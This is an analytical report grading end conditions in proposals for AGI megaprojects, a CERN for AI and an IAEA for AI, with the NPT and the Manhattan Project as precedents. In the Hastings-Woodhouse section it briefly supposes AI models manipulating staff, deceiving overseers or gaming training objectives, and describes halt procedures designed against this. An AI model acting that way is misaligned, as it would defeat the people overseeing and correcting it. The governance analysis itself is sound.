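# End conditions in proposals for AGI megaprojects and international AI agencies

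## What an end condition is and what would make it checkable

Researchers and campaigners have published plans to put advanced AI under a single authority. Some want a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Others want an international laboratory, or a worldwide ban with an agency to enforce it. They disagree about who should hold the power, but they all think the next stretch of AI development is too dangerous to leave to a race between companies and states.

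An end condition is a stated event, state of the world, date or decision on which a project, agency or ban stops, changes hands or is renegotiated. If one body has sole control of advanced AI throughout a dangerous period, people could use an end condition in its founding text to judge whether that period is over.

End conditions matter in large part because of concentrated power. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four scenarios on four dangers: loss of control over AI, misuse, war, and "bad lock-in", such as a stable global authoritarian regime. They rate the lock-in danger of a US government project as high. They favour an internationally coordinated halt, which they rate low on the first three dangers and medium on lock-in, so even supporters of a halt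 consider lock-in its greatest danger. An exclusive right to build superhuman AI, or to forbid it, is very valuable to whoever holds it. The holder will probably also have the best information about whether the danger has passed, and if the founding text has no end condition, the holder's own opinion will decide when the right ends.

There are reasons to leave an end condition vague, though. If a fixed date arrived before anyone knew how to build the technology safely, it would open the field too early. A condition drafted in ignorance might be met on paper while the danger remained. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is no reliable way to predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. That makes it hard to name the right evidence years ahead. But if drafters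 leave the end open, somebody will still have to decide it later, when the institution is already running.

### What might end, and how

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially more capable than people at all of them. Neither definition is precise enough to base a legal consequence on. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, use roughly these meanings in their main text, but their attached draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could test for.

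The draft therefore relies on a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model. It would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. An inspector can estimate the number of operations from the chips and the running time. But a fixed threshold allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, 10^24 operations would train a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 today, which is 3^5, or 243, times as many. Partly for this reason, they would also restrict research on algorithms. Anyone writing an end condition faces the same choice between a quantity that outsiders can measure and what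 people are worried about.

A moratorium is a ban intended to be temporary. Barnett and Scher describe their halt as a moratorium lasting until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. Taken alone, the phrase does not specify whose confidence counts or what would justify it. They list the nature of a successful end-state as an open research question for each of their four scenarios.

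People loosely call several different events "the end". Dissolution legally ends an institution and includes what happens to its assets, staff and models. In a handover, the institution's powers or technology pass to another body and the work continues, much as the World Trade Organization replaced the institutional structure of the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade but kept the agreement's rules. Lifting removes a ban or limit, whether or not the body enforcing it survives, as when the UN Security Council lifted most of its nuclear sanctions on Iran after the 2015 deal. Renegotiation reopens the terms and may leave the arrangement stronger, weaker or much the same.

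A plan can be exact about one of these and omit the others. For instance, governments might lift a ban on training large models while the agency that tracks the world's AI chips keeps its inspectors, budget and databases.

### Six questions and three grades

The same six questions can be put to any of these plans:

1. What event, date or state of the world triggers the end?
2. What evidence would show that the trigger has occurred, and to what standard?
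3. Who verifies that evidence, and do they stand outside the institution?
4. Who decides, by what majority, and does anyone hold a veto?
5. What follows for the institution, its powers, its staff and its models?
6. What is the default: if nobody takes a decision, does the arrangement continue or lapse?

Verifying that a safety standard has been met is separate from deciding whether to lift a ban. A council of governments could vote to keep the ban even after a team of scientists certified that the standard had been met.

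The default, meaning what happens if no decision is reached, is easy to overlook and can matter more than the voting rule. A sunset clause ends an arrangement on a set date unless somebody renews it. If a council consists of two states, each with a veto, and they disagree about whether to continue, the arrangement ends under a sunset clause. Under a text of unlimited duration, it continues for as long as they disagree.

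A trigger can be a date, a condition or a vote. A date is the easiest to check, but it takes no account of whether the danger has passed. A condition can track the danger, and some conditions are fully checkable. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* gives the example of the Convention on the Political Rights of Women, which ceases to be in force once withdrawals bring the number of parties below six. The list of members is enough to check that. "AI is now safe" is also a condition, but it specifies nothing that can be counted. A provision for ending by vote specifies who will decide, but it may let them decide on any grounds.

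An end can also be implied rather than stated, as when a budget runs out or a project completes its only task. Helfer notes that in practice a treaty may end when the parties have performed all their obligations, by implication, or through disuse. For an AI project, an implied end is a poor substitute for a stated one. A laboratory whose five-year funding expires will stop training models, but the expiry doesn't determine who gets the models it has already trained.

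Each answer is graded as specified, sketched or undefined. An answer is specified if an outsider could apply it as written, sketched if the text points toward an answer but leaves a gap to be filled later, and undefined if the text gives only a general purpose. A plan as a whole is specified only if an outsider could apply its trigger, evidence and decision rule as written. Automatic expiry on a fixed date qualifies because it needs no decision. A plan with no trigger is undefined, and any other plan is sketched. A verifiable exit criterion is an end condition that someone outside the institution could check against evidence named in advance.

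### The treaty clauses that do this work

International lawyers have long dealt with such questions, and they put most of the answers in a treaty's final clauses. These clauses are mainly procedural, but they "can have a significant impact on substance as well", according to the United Nations drafting handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003).

A duration clause gives a treaty either a fixed term or an unlimited one, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A few treaties also schedule their own renegotiation. A treaty with an unlimited term can still end. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles for an unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019.

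Lawyers distinguish withdrawal, in which one state leaves a treaty, from termination, which ends the treaty for everyone. Helfer explains that a treaty with many members generally stays in force when one state leaves, but a two-party treaty ends when either party does. So a right to withdraw from a global AI agency is seldom an end condition for the agency, but a right to withdraw from a deal between two powers is an end condition for the deal.

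An amendment clause governs changes to the text. If the drafters left out an end condition, the parties may be able to add one later by amendment, but whoever can block amendments can block that addition. At review conferences, often held every few years, the parties examine how the treaty is working but usually cannot end it. A termination clause provides for ending the treaty. If the treaty also creates an institution, it needs a dissolution clause to deal with the institution's property and staff.

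Where a treaty lacks exit clauses, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies default rules. The parties may end the treaty at any time if they all consent. A single state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give twelve months' notice. The meaning of "nature" is disputed. Sir Humphrey Waldock, reporting to the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, proposed two lists. States could leave a treaty that founded an international organization, among other types, while a disarmament treaty would continue indefinitely. His proposal split the commission, and the present rule is a compromise. A treaty that banned dangerous AI and founded an agency to enforce the ban would arguably have belonged on both lists, so its drafters would have good reason to include explicit exit terms.

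### The NPT's 25-year clause

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968 and in force from 1970, makes a good first test because it resembles many of the AI plans. A few states keep a dangerous technology, and the rest agree not to acquire it and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, all parties commit to pursuing negotiations on nuclear disarmament. The treaty also has an unusual clause about its own future.

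Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), required a conference 25 years after the treaty entered into force. At the conference, a majority of the parties would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods".

| Question | Answer in the 1968 text | Grade |
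|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A conference 25 years after entry into force | Specified |
| Evidence | Nothing on what the parties should weigh | Undefined |
| Verifier | None for this decision | Undefined |
| Decider | A majority of the parties, with no veto | Specified |
| What follows | Indefinite force or further fixed periods; nothing on what happens when a last period expires | Sketched |
| Default | No rule if the parties fail to reach a majority | Undefined |

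By the rule above, the end condition as a whole counts as sketched. The drafters fixed a date, a voting rule and a list of options, which didn't include stopping. They set no test for choosing among the options, so a state could base its vote on whether it thought the nuclear powers had broken their disarmament promise, or vote without considering the question.

The conference met in New York in April and May 1995, with 175 of the 178 parties present, according to the Acronym Institute's *ACRONYM Report No.7* (1995). A majority of all the parties was 90. Canada proposed indefinite extension on behalf of 103 parties, and eight more later sponsored the proposal. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) recounts that many non-nuclear states feared indefinite extension would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever, with nobody able to hold them to account. On 11 May the conference's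 president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, announced that a majority clearly existed, and the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote.

In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia's delegate objected that the decision to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely lacked consensus and that a secret ballot would have gone differently. He said it gave the nuclear states a "carte blanche", and by his figures the two largest arsenals together had grown from 38,700 warheads in 1970 to 40,000. Malaysia and others had wanted the treaty to roll over in 25-year periods. He thought this would have kept it in force in practice while leaving the parties a legal basis for judging one another's performance. China's delegate replied, in effect, that nobody should read the extension as a permanent right to nuclear weapons. Rolling terms also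 have a drawback, since a useful treaty could end at any renewal date.

The doubters got a package of decisions. NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (1995) contains the texts. One decision strengthened the five-yearly review conferences, and another set out principles and objectives, including three disarmament measures. Only one of the three, a treaty banning nuclear tests, had a deadline for finishing negotiations (1996). The nuclear states were otherwise to make "systematic and progressive efforts". The extension decision refers to these commitments in its preamble but doesn't depend on them, so missing a goal would not reopen the question of how long the treaty lasts. The Acronym Institute reports that the same conference then failed to agree on a final declaration, so the parties had settled how long the treaty should run without agreeing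 on how well it had worked.

The 2010 review conference succeeded, but the 2015 conference and the one after it ended without an agreed substantive outcome, according to UNODA's overview page, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. A state can still withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Changing the treaty for everyone is much harder, because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all the nuclear-weapon states in the treaty. In 1995 a simple majority could have put the treaty on a fixed term over the nuclear powers' objections, but the parties gave up that option when they extended it indefinitely.

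## A US Manhattan Project for AGI

The best-known American plans for a national AI project mostly don't include a term, a review or a successor body. Congress could write all three into the founding law without negotiating with other countries, whereas the states that drafted the NPT had to bargain with one another over how long it should last.

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a twelve-member body that advises Congress, put an AGI project first among its 32 recommendations. Its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners voted for, asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". According to the report, people generally define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive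 domains", which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The goal is ambiguous because a system that only matched people at everything would meet the first description but not the second, which is close to what most writers call superintelligence.

The commissioners added two specific measures. Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with money for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that puts defence orders first at American suppliers. The contracts should advance the policy at a pace consistent with "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". Leadership has to be maintained, so a programme with that goal has no natural end point, unlike one that aims only to acquire AGI.

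The recommendation includes no fixed term, review or successor body, and it doesn't cover what happens after AGI is acquired. The commissioners did set deadlines elsewhere in the same list, asking for an intelligence assessment on China within 180 days and notice to Congress within 30 days of certain export licences. They also listed a possible return to annual reviews as a benefit of repealing China's permanent trade status.

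The recommendation was only a few lines of advice, and Congress would have had to fill in the rest. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would run through contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". He compared it to the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project. Anyone could tell when those two had reached their goals. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the US government had the capability than China's, and that the country would have to confront risks along the way.

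The Commission gives its reasoning in the chapter of USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that carries the recommendation. It argues that a lead in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power and bring benefits far into the century. If so, most of the benefit comes from getting there first, and what follows can wait. A later paper for the Commission, Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), makes that harder to believe. It repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but describes China as seeking leadership through wide adoption and constant iteration. Chinese firms release cheap open models, factories use them, and the factories' data improves the next models. Luong leaves open whether Beijing prefers this strategy or has adapted to a shortage of chips. Either way, an American claim to have acquired AGI wouldn't end that competition.

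### Aschenbrenner's project, a MIRI scenario and the Genesis Mission

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a much fuller version in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, five months before the Commission reported. He expects the US government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through a joint venture with the AI laboratories and cloud companies, and to move the core researchers into a secure facility. He expects the project to continue past AGI, with automated researchers speeding up AI research until it produces superintelligence around 2030, which the government would use to secure the country's military position.

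When it becomes clear that the United States will win, he would have it offer China and other adversaries non-interference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits if they accept a non-proliferation regime. Once the initial peril has passed, the companies in the project would develop civilian uses privately, while military uses would stay with the government. His model is Boeing, which built bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner.

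The proposal includes a partial handover and a trigger for it, so its end condition counts as sketched. But it includes no test for whether the peril has passed and provides for nobody to certify that it has, so the people running the project would probably decide for themselves whether to hand over part of it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a scenario called the US National Project, which draws on Aschenbrenner and on Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Its end-state is American global dominance. The government races to build advanced AI, turns its lead into a decisive advantage, and establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. To succeed, it must stay ahead of other countries, avoid war with them, keep the technology from terrorists, keep control of the AI systems themselves and prevent a power grab at home. MIRI's researchers rate the risks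 of lock-in, loss of control and war as high. They rate only misuse as low, since few people would have access to the technology.

The project would have to continue after reaching that end-state, because controlling what every other country may build requires inspectors, intelligence and a credible threat for as long as others are able to build it. Success would therefore create a permanent institution, or at least one with no obvious reason to close. Anyone drafting an exit would need to answer two of the scenario's open research questions: how to measure the American lead, and how the project could recognise that its strategy is too dangerous.

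President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, signed on 24 November 2025, compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's but doesn't set AGI as a goal. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, and to use it to train scientific models and AI agents for work in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

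The executive order for the Genesis Mission gave officials 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The energy secretary must also report to the president every year. The mission therefore has a regular review, which the Commission's programme lacked, but the review covers progress, and no finding in it would end the mission. The order sets no term and names no successor. Under general law, an executive order stays in force until a president revokes or replaces it, although the mission still depends on Congress for money.

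### GPT-6 Astra as a test of "AGI acquired"

If Congress had adopted the Commission's recommendation, and everyone had read it as ending the project once the country had AGI, they might still have disagreed about whether that point had been reached. OpenAI began rolling out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, and a dispute followed over whether it was AGI.

In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a test of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the day of the rollout, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features OpenAI designed. The foundation treats the lower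 score as the like-for-like one.

On this one test, an official applying the "as good as" half of the Commission's definition could therefore have found Astra far behind people or level with them, depending on the choice of software, which the definition doesn't mention. The other half requires superiority at every task, so a single failure would defeat the claim, and there were failures to cite. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, Help Net Security reported that same month that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

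The ARC Prize Foundation said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, disputed that it was, according to a September report in the newspaper Expansión entitled *AGI has arrived*. The Commission's text gives neither of them, nor OpenAI, any standing to decide whether a system is AGI. In a project built on contracts, OpenAI would probably be a contractor. It would then have a reason to deny having built AGI if its funding stopped at that point, or to claim AGI early if a bonus were due.

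Microsoft and OpenAI have handled this better than the Commission did. When they revised their partnership in October 2025, they agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, so those rights would end even if the experts never agreed.

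Agreement that Astra was AGI would not have ended any of these projects. Under the recommendation, the contracts would have continued in order to support US leadership. Aschenbrenner's project would have been entering its most intense phase, and the US National Project would still have had to convert its lead into dominance. A private company also built Astra without a Manhattan Project, so if Astra counted, an American firm would have had AGI before the programme began. It isn't clear whether that would mean the government had "acquired" it.

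### Planning to turn back

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites the Commission's recommendation as a sign that the US government may want more control, and examines how to make a single government project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the project should exist. Drawing on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, she says its priorities should be to find out how hard alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) is, to keep the option of turning back, and to envision the end-state.

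She thinks the project's leaders need a plan beyond getting to AGI first, and that planning for the end state should ideally start when the project does, or long before. They should work out how to handle threats of attack or sabotage as the project nears success. They should also plan in detail how to use a decisive advantage without violence, while leaving adversaries their sovereignty and giving them no cause to retaliate. She thinks this may prove impossible, in which case the project should make gaining an advantage a lower priority and turn to diplomacy.

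These are conditions a good end-state would meet, and she leaves the project to design the end-state itself. She doesn't settle who would hold the models afterwards or when the secure sites would close. Concentration of power is the main reason for wanting an end condition, but she puts it outside her scope, apart from recommending an emergency plan in case of an internal coup.

She sets out far more procedures for turning back. She proposes checkpoints for each model: before the main training run, after it, before the project's own staff use the model, and whenever the model gets access to new systems or data. At each one, the technical team must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. A civilian board of experts can approve that step only by a supermajority. The work therefore stops if the team can't make its case or the board is too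 divided, a default that the other plans lack.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run in an emergency. The request would go to a designated colleague who has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The staff member who called the halt might have an hour to justify it to the compliance and risk teams, and a credible warning would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours. The board would then decide whether to resume training. The president could also order an immediate halt, but would have to go through the same designated person because the data centres would have no outside connection for a remote switch. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that giving junior staff this power makes sabotage easier, but would limit the damage by requiring senior approval for longer pauses.

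She models the board's appointment process on that of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five members, no more than three from one party, and the Senate confirms them. The Safety Board can only make recommendations, but she wants Congress to give the AGI board binding powers closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

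The NRC requires nuclear reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, but AI developers have no agreed way to produce a comparable figure. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's. She concludes that pauses are likely, and that following her rules would delay AGI until the science caught up.

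Under her plan, the United States would use a pause to tell China that it has stopped, ideally with verifiable evidence of the capabilities that caused alarm, and to start work on a non-proliferation treaty. Meanwhile, a separate team at a national laboratory would develop ways to verify compliance with such a treaty, including controls built into AI chips, because inspectors can't tell which computations break the rules by walking through a data centre. American and Soviet scientists cooperated on similar work in 1988, when they tested seismic methods for monitoring limits on nuclear tests.

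Her design puts strong limits on each model but much weaker ones on the project itself. The board rules only on technical safety, and the project's leaders decide whether to abandon the race. She says they should do so on "compelling evidence" that they can't build AGI safely in time. She suggests treating it as evidence that alignment is hard if models keep deceiving their overseers or gaming their training objectives, and as evidence that it is easier if remedies keep working as models grow. But she sets no level at which the leaders would have to give up, and people chosen to win a race may be slow to recognize when they should. A pause could also go on for years without anyone deciding what happens to the staff, the chips or the trained models.

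| Question | USCC recommendation | Aschenbrenner | Genesis Mission order | Hastings-Woodhouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Undefined: acquiring AGI is a purpose with no end attached | Sketched: the initial peril has passed | Undefined | Sketched: compelling evidence that safe AGI isn't feasible |
| Evidence | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined: annual reports cover progress | Sketched: signs of how hard alignment is; safety cases |
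| Verifier | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Sketched: a board under statute, with risk and audit teams |
| Decider | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Sketched: the board for each model, the leaders for the project |
| What follows | Undefined | Sketched: companies take civilian uses, government keeps military ones | Undefined | Sketched: disclosure to China and treaty talks |
| Default | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined in the text; in law the order continues | Sketched: a model stops without approval, the project continues |

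### How the original project ended

The US Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 without providing for a successor. Fear of a German bomb drove the effort. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

That same month saw the first meetings of the Interim Committee, a mostly civilian group advising on the bomb and on postwar control of atomic energy. It was called interim because its members expected Congress to create a permanent body. By July, War Department lawyers were drafting a bill. So officials planned a handover only a few weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, almost three years into the work.

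Congress then argued for most of a year about who should control atomic energy. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against an early bill that they thought left too much power with the military. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, with five civilian members, and transferred to it the project's fissionable material, bombs and bomb parts, production plants, research facilities, patents, contracts and technical information. The commission took over at midnight on 31 December 1946, nearly seventeen months after Hiroshima. The Army's Manhattan District formally closed in August 1947. The work continued through both the handover and the closure.

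The 1946 Act set no end date for the new commission, but it attached an end condition to one of its restrictions. It barred the exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards against destructive uses were in place. The provision specified a trigger and who would decide whether it had been met, and it kept the ban in place by default, but it left Congress to judge what counted as "effective". Congress never made the declaration. It relaxed the restriction largely for other reasons in a new Atomic Energy Act in 1954, after the Soviet Union and Britain had tested their own bombs.

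Civilian control didn't shrink the weapons program either. The United States had roughly a dozen bombs when the Atomic Energy Commission took over and more than 30,000 by the late 1960s. The commission lasted until January 1975, when its work passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate research agency.

### Whether to leave the end open

People who want the United States to race have reasons not to set end conditions in advance. Kuiken told Axios that the country should assume China could surprise it at any time and shouldn't count on the intelligence agencies for a warning. A project that had to stop at a set date or capability might stop with a rival only a few months behind, and a rival who knew the terms could plan around them. Aschenbrenner argues that a comfortable lead gives a project time for safety work, so stopping early might make the technology more dangerous. Benchmark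 scores also change too fast to write into a law. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%, and less than six months later Astra reached 62.7%.

These are good arguments against using a fixed date or a test score to end the project, but they don't justify a founding law that neither names who would decide to end it nor requires a review. Congress could require itself to vote every two years, on classified evidence, and the project's authority would lapse unless Congress renewed it. A rival would learn when the vote was due but not how it would go. Ordinary deadlock in Congress might end a project the country needed. But the Commission's proposal would leave Congress with much less control than usual, since multiyear contracting authority would loosen the check it normally has through yearly budgets.

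The project would also need someone to keep checking whether there is a race. Hastings-Woodhouse recounts that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious than it should have been. For instance, it accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. She proposes making a body separate from the people building AGI responsible for intelligence on rivals, so that nobody could exaggerate a threat to justify going faster. But the project's leaders could ignore that body unless a scheduled decision depended on its findings.

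The harder disagreement is over whether rivals would believe a stated limit on American control. A country that expects that control to be permanent has more reason to sabotage the project or threaten war over it, and a stated limit might reassure it. Supporters of racing can fairly reply that no written limit will make a country give up a decisive advantage once it has one. Aschenbrenner's offer of non-interference has this weakness, because it comes after the other side has lost and has only America's word to rely on. But if promises become less credible as the lead grows, the limits should be written early, while Congress and other governments can still enforce them. Congress could take the bomb away from the Army in 1946 because the Army still depended on Congress for money and people, whereas a project whose AI systems did most of its work would need less of both.

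## A CERN for AI and an IAEA for AI

Congress could write limits on an American AGI project into law, but other governments would have no vote on those limits. An international body would give them a vote, and most proposals for one follow one of two models. CERN, the particle physics laboratory, lets European governments share machines that none of them could pay for alone. A "CERN for AI" would pool money, chips and researchers in the same way, and build AI systems itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. An "IAEA for AI" would inspect the companies and governments that train the largest models.

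If governments set up a laboratory to solve a stated problem, they can in principle see when it has solved it, then close it or give it something else to do. An inspectorate normally has no such end point. A year without violations might mean that the world no longer needs the rules, or that inspections are deterring people from breaking them, and it is hard to tell which from the inspectors' reports. UNMOVIC, the UN body that searched for Iraq's banned weapons, was an exception because it had only one country to deal with. The Security Council closed it in June 2007, four years after the American-led invasion, and ordered strict control of the sensitive parts of its archive, which could have helped someone build such weapons. Inspectors of AI worldwide would not have such a limited task.

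### The European laboratory

In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has published two reports on what such a body might look like. In the first, *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argued that nobody yet knew how to make advanced AI safe and reliable, and that the EU shouldn't leave the problem to foreign companies. They wanted about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips on no more than five campuses, which they thought would make the laboratory competitive with the leading companies by 2026. They estimated the cost at €31.5 billion from 2025 to 2028, within a range of €30–35 billion. Roughly €24.5 billion was for chips, networking and buildings, and €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff.

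The three years are the period the cost estimate covers. In the second report, *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) wrote that the initial money "cannot sustain operations indefinitely" and asked for long-term commitments. AI chips last about four years, so the laboratory would have to replace its most expensive equipment soon after the first budget ran out. If governments then refused to pay, the work would stop without anyone having decided that it was complete. Juijn and colleagues wrote that Europe could rent the chips to companies and academics if it turned out to have started too late, but they have no similar plan for the models.

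Petropoulos and colleagues propose a mission to "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up applications that benefit society, but they give no test of success for either goal. They do hint at an end when they compare the laboratory to a greenhouse, where European technology can grow until it can survive outside, and they expect innovation to carry on "long after public intervention ends". An outsider could try to judge whether the technology had reached that point from the revenues of European AI firms or the venture capital they raise, but the blueprint includes no such measure. There would also be reasons to keep a laboratory founded partly for security open after the industry had recovered.

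The individual research programmes do have time limits. CFG borrows their design from ARPA, the American defence research agency (now DARPA). ARPA-type agencies hire a programme director with an ambitious idea, give that person money and unusual freedom, and end the programme after a fixed period. At CERN for AI, a director would spend three months refining a plan with independent experts, who would then recommend whether to go ahead. Approved programmes would run for five to seven years, with outside reviews along the way. At the end, the laboratory would publish the results openly, license them to partner or spin-off companies or, in rare cases, sell products itself.

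That ends a programme fairly completely, but the institution continues. Petropoulos and colleagues say the laboratory would still be worthwhile if only about a tenth of its programmes met their goals. Failure is therefore ordinary there, and ending one programme frees money for the next. Programme terms also outlast the first budget, which covers three years, so a programme that began on the first day would still have two to four years left when that budget ended.

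Government representatives would sit on the laboratory's main board. Their votes would be weighted partly by how much each country had invested, and major decisions would require a weighted supermajority. Closing the laboratory would presumably be a major decision, though it isn't among the board's listed duties. A separate expert board would draft a "Responsible Governance Plan" with triggers agreed in advance. For instance, if the laboratory's models became dangerous enough, staff might need security clearances. These triggers have the if-then form of an end condition, but all the examples tighten control rather than close the laboratory.

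Access to the models would also narrow as they improved. The laboratory would release early models openly, license riskier ones to vetted firms, and keep the most dangerous on its own computers, selling only their output. Each step has good safety reasons, but together they mean the laboratory would hold the most exclusive technology when members had the strongest reason to ask whether it should continue.

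CFG's choice of legal form might supply the missing end date. The blueprint recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private research body under EU law, because the EU can set one up quickly and it can pay competitive salaries. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. Its 2021 regulation establishes it only until the end of 2033 and includes rules for winding it up. If governments copied that, CERN for AI would lapse on a set date unless the EU passed a new law. This is an inference from EU practice, which Petropoulos and colleagues don't discuss. The EU can also change such dates. EuroHPC's first regulation, from 2018, set an end date of 2026, but the EU replaced that regulation in 2021.

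### Brundage's four steps

Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, describes a more global laboratory in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. It would be a coalition of companies and countries that starts small, ideally under American leadership, and eventually includes everyone. The coalition would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then pool safety research and agree on a plan for scaling up, then scale AI far beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute the benefits around the world. Brundage expects these steps to overlap.

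He would count the first step as a success if the world had very high confidence that nobody could remove a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. Outsiders could partly check this through the regular break-in attempts he wants, perhaps by America's National Security Agency. For the second step, he suggests a public debate about how much risk to accept, such as a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in return for the next level of capability. If the project couldn't reduce the risk to the agreed level in time, it could slow down, but only for as long as its lead over outsiders allowed.

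The last step has no end point, because members could always distribute a better model or use it on another problem. If they published the weights of their most capable model, the collaboration would lose its exclusive control of the technology, which would be close to handing it over to the whole world. Brundage treats this as one possibility and notes that nobody could undo it. He also worries that the project might become an ineffective bureaucracy, and asks, "How could the collaboration be wound down gracefully?" He wants governments to discuss that before they begin, but doesn't offer an answer.

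The question is hard to answer because members might vote for their own advantage. Brundage notes that a country with a secret AI project might use its vote to slow the collaboration and buy time to catch up. Such a country would have an even stronger reason to vote for closure. Members could protect the project by requiring unanimity to close it, but then a single member that profited from the arrangement could keep it going. Brundage suggests leaving some decisions to randomly chosen people with no stake beyond humanity's survival, but governments probably would not let them close a project on this scale.

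### How CERN would close

The real CERN began with a provisional council, which European governments agreed to set up in February 1952 to plan the laboratory. They extended that agreement on 30 June 1953, one day before the date of the permanent treaty, the CERN Convention (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1960, preamble). When the treaty took effect in September 1954, the new organization replaced the council but kept its French initials.

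CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) has separate articles on withdrawal, on members that fail in their obligations, and on dissolution. Under the dissolution article, Article XIV, CERN must dissolve if it has fewer than five member states, and the members may dissolve it at any time by agreement. Switzerland, as the state where CERN has its seat, carries out the liquidation unless the members agree otherwise. Any surplus goes to the states that are members at the time of dissolution, in proportion to what they have paid in since joining, and those states also cover any deficit.

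The end condition is specified, since an outsider could apply all of this, but it depends on whether governments still want to belong, not on physics. CERN built the Large Hadron Collider in large part to look for the Higgs boson. It announced the discovery in 2012, then carried on with new questions and a more powerful version of the collider. When a laboratory completes a mission, its members have an occasion to close it, but they may well keep it open.

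ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, has a more definite end. Its members signed an agreement in 2006 that initially lasts 35 years and can be extended by up to ten. They set aside the last five years of the original term for shutting the reactor down safely. They had to plan for this before building it because a fusion reactor leaves radioactive parts behind.

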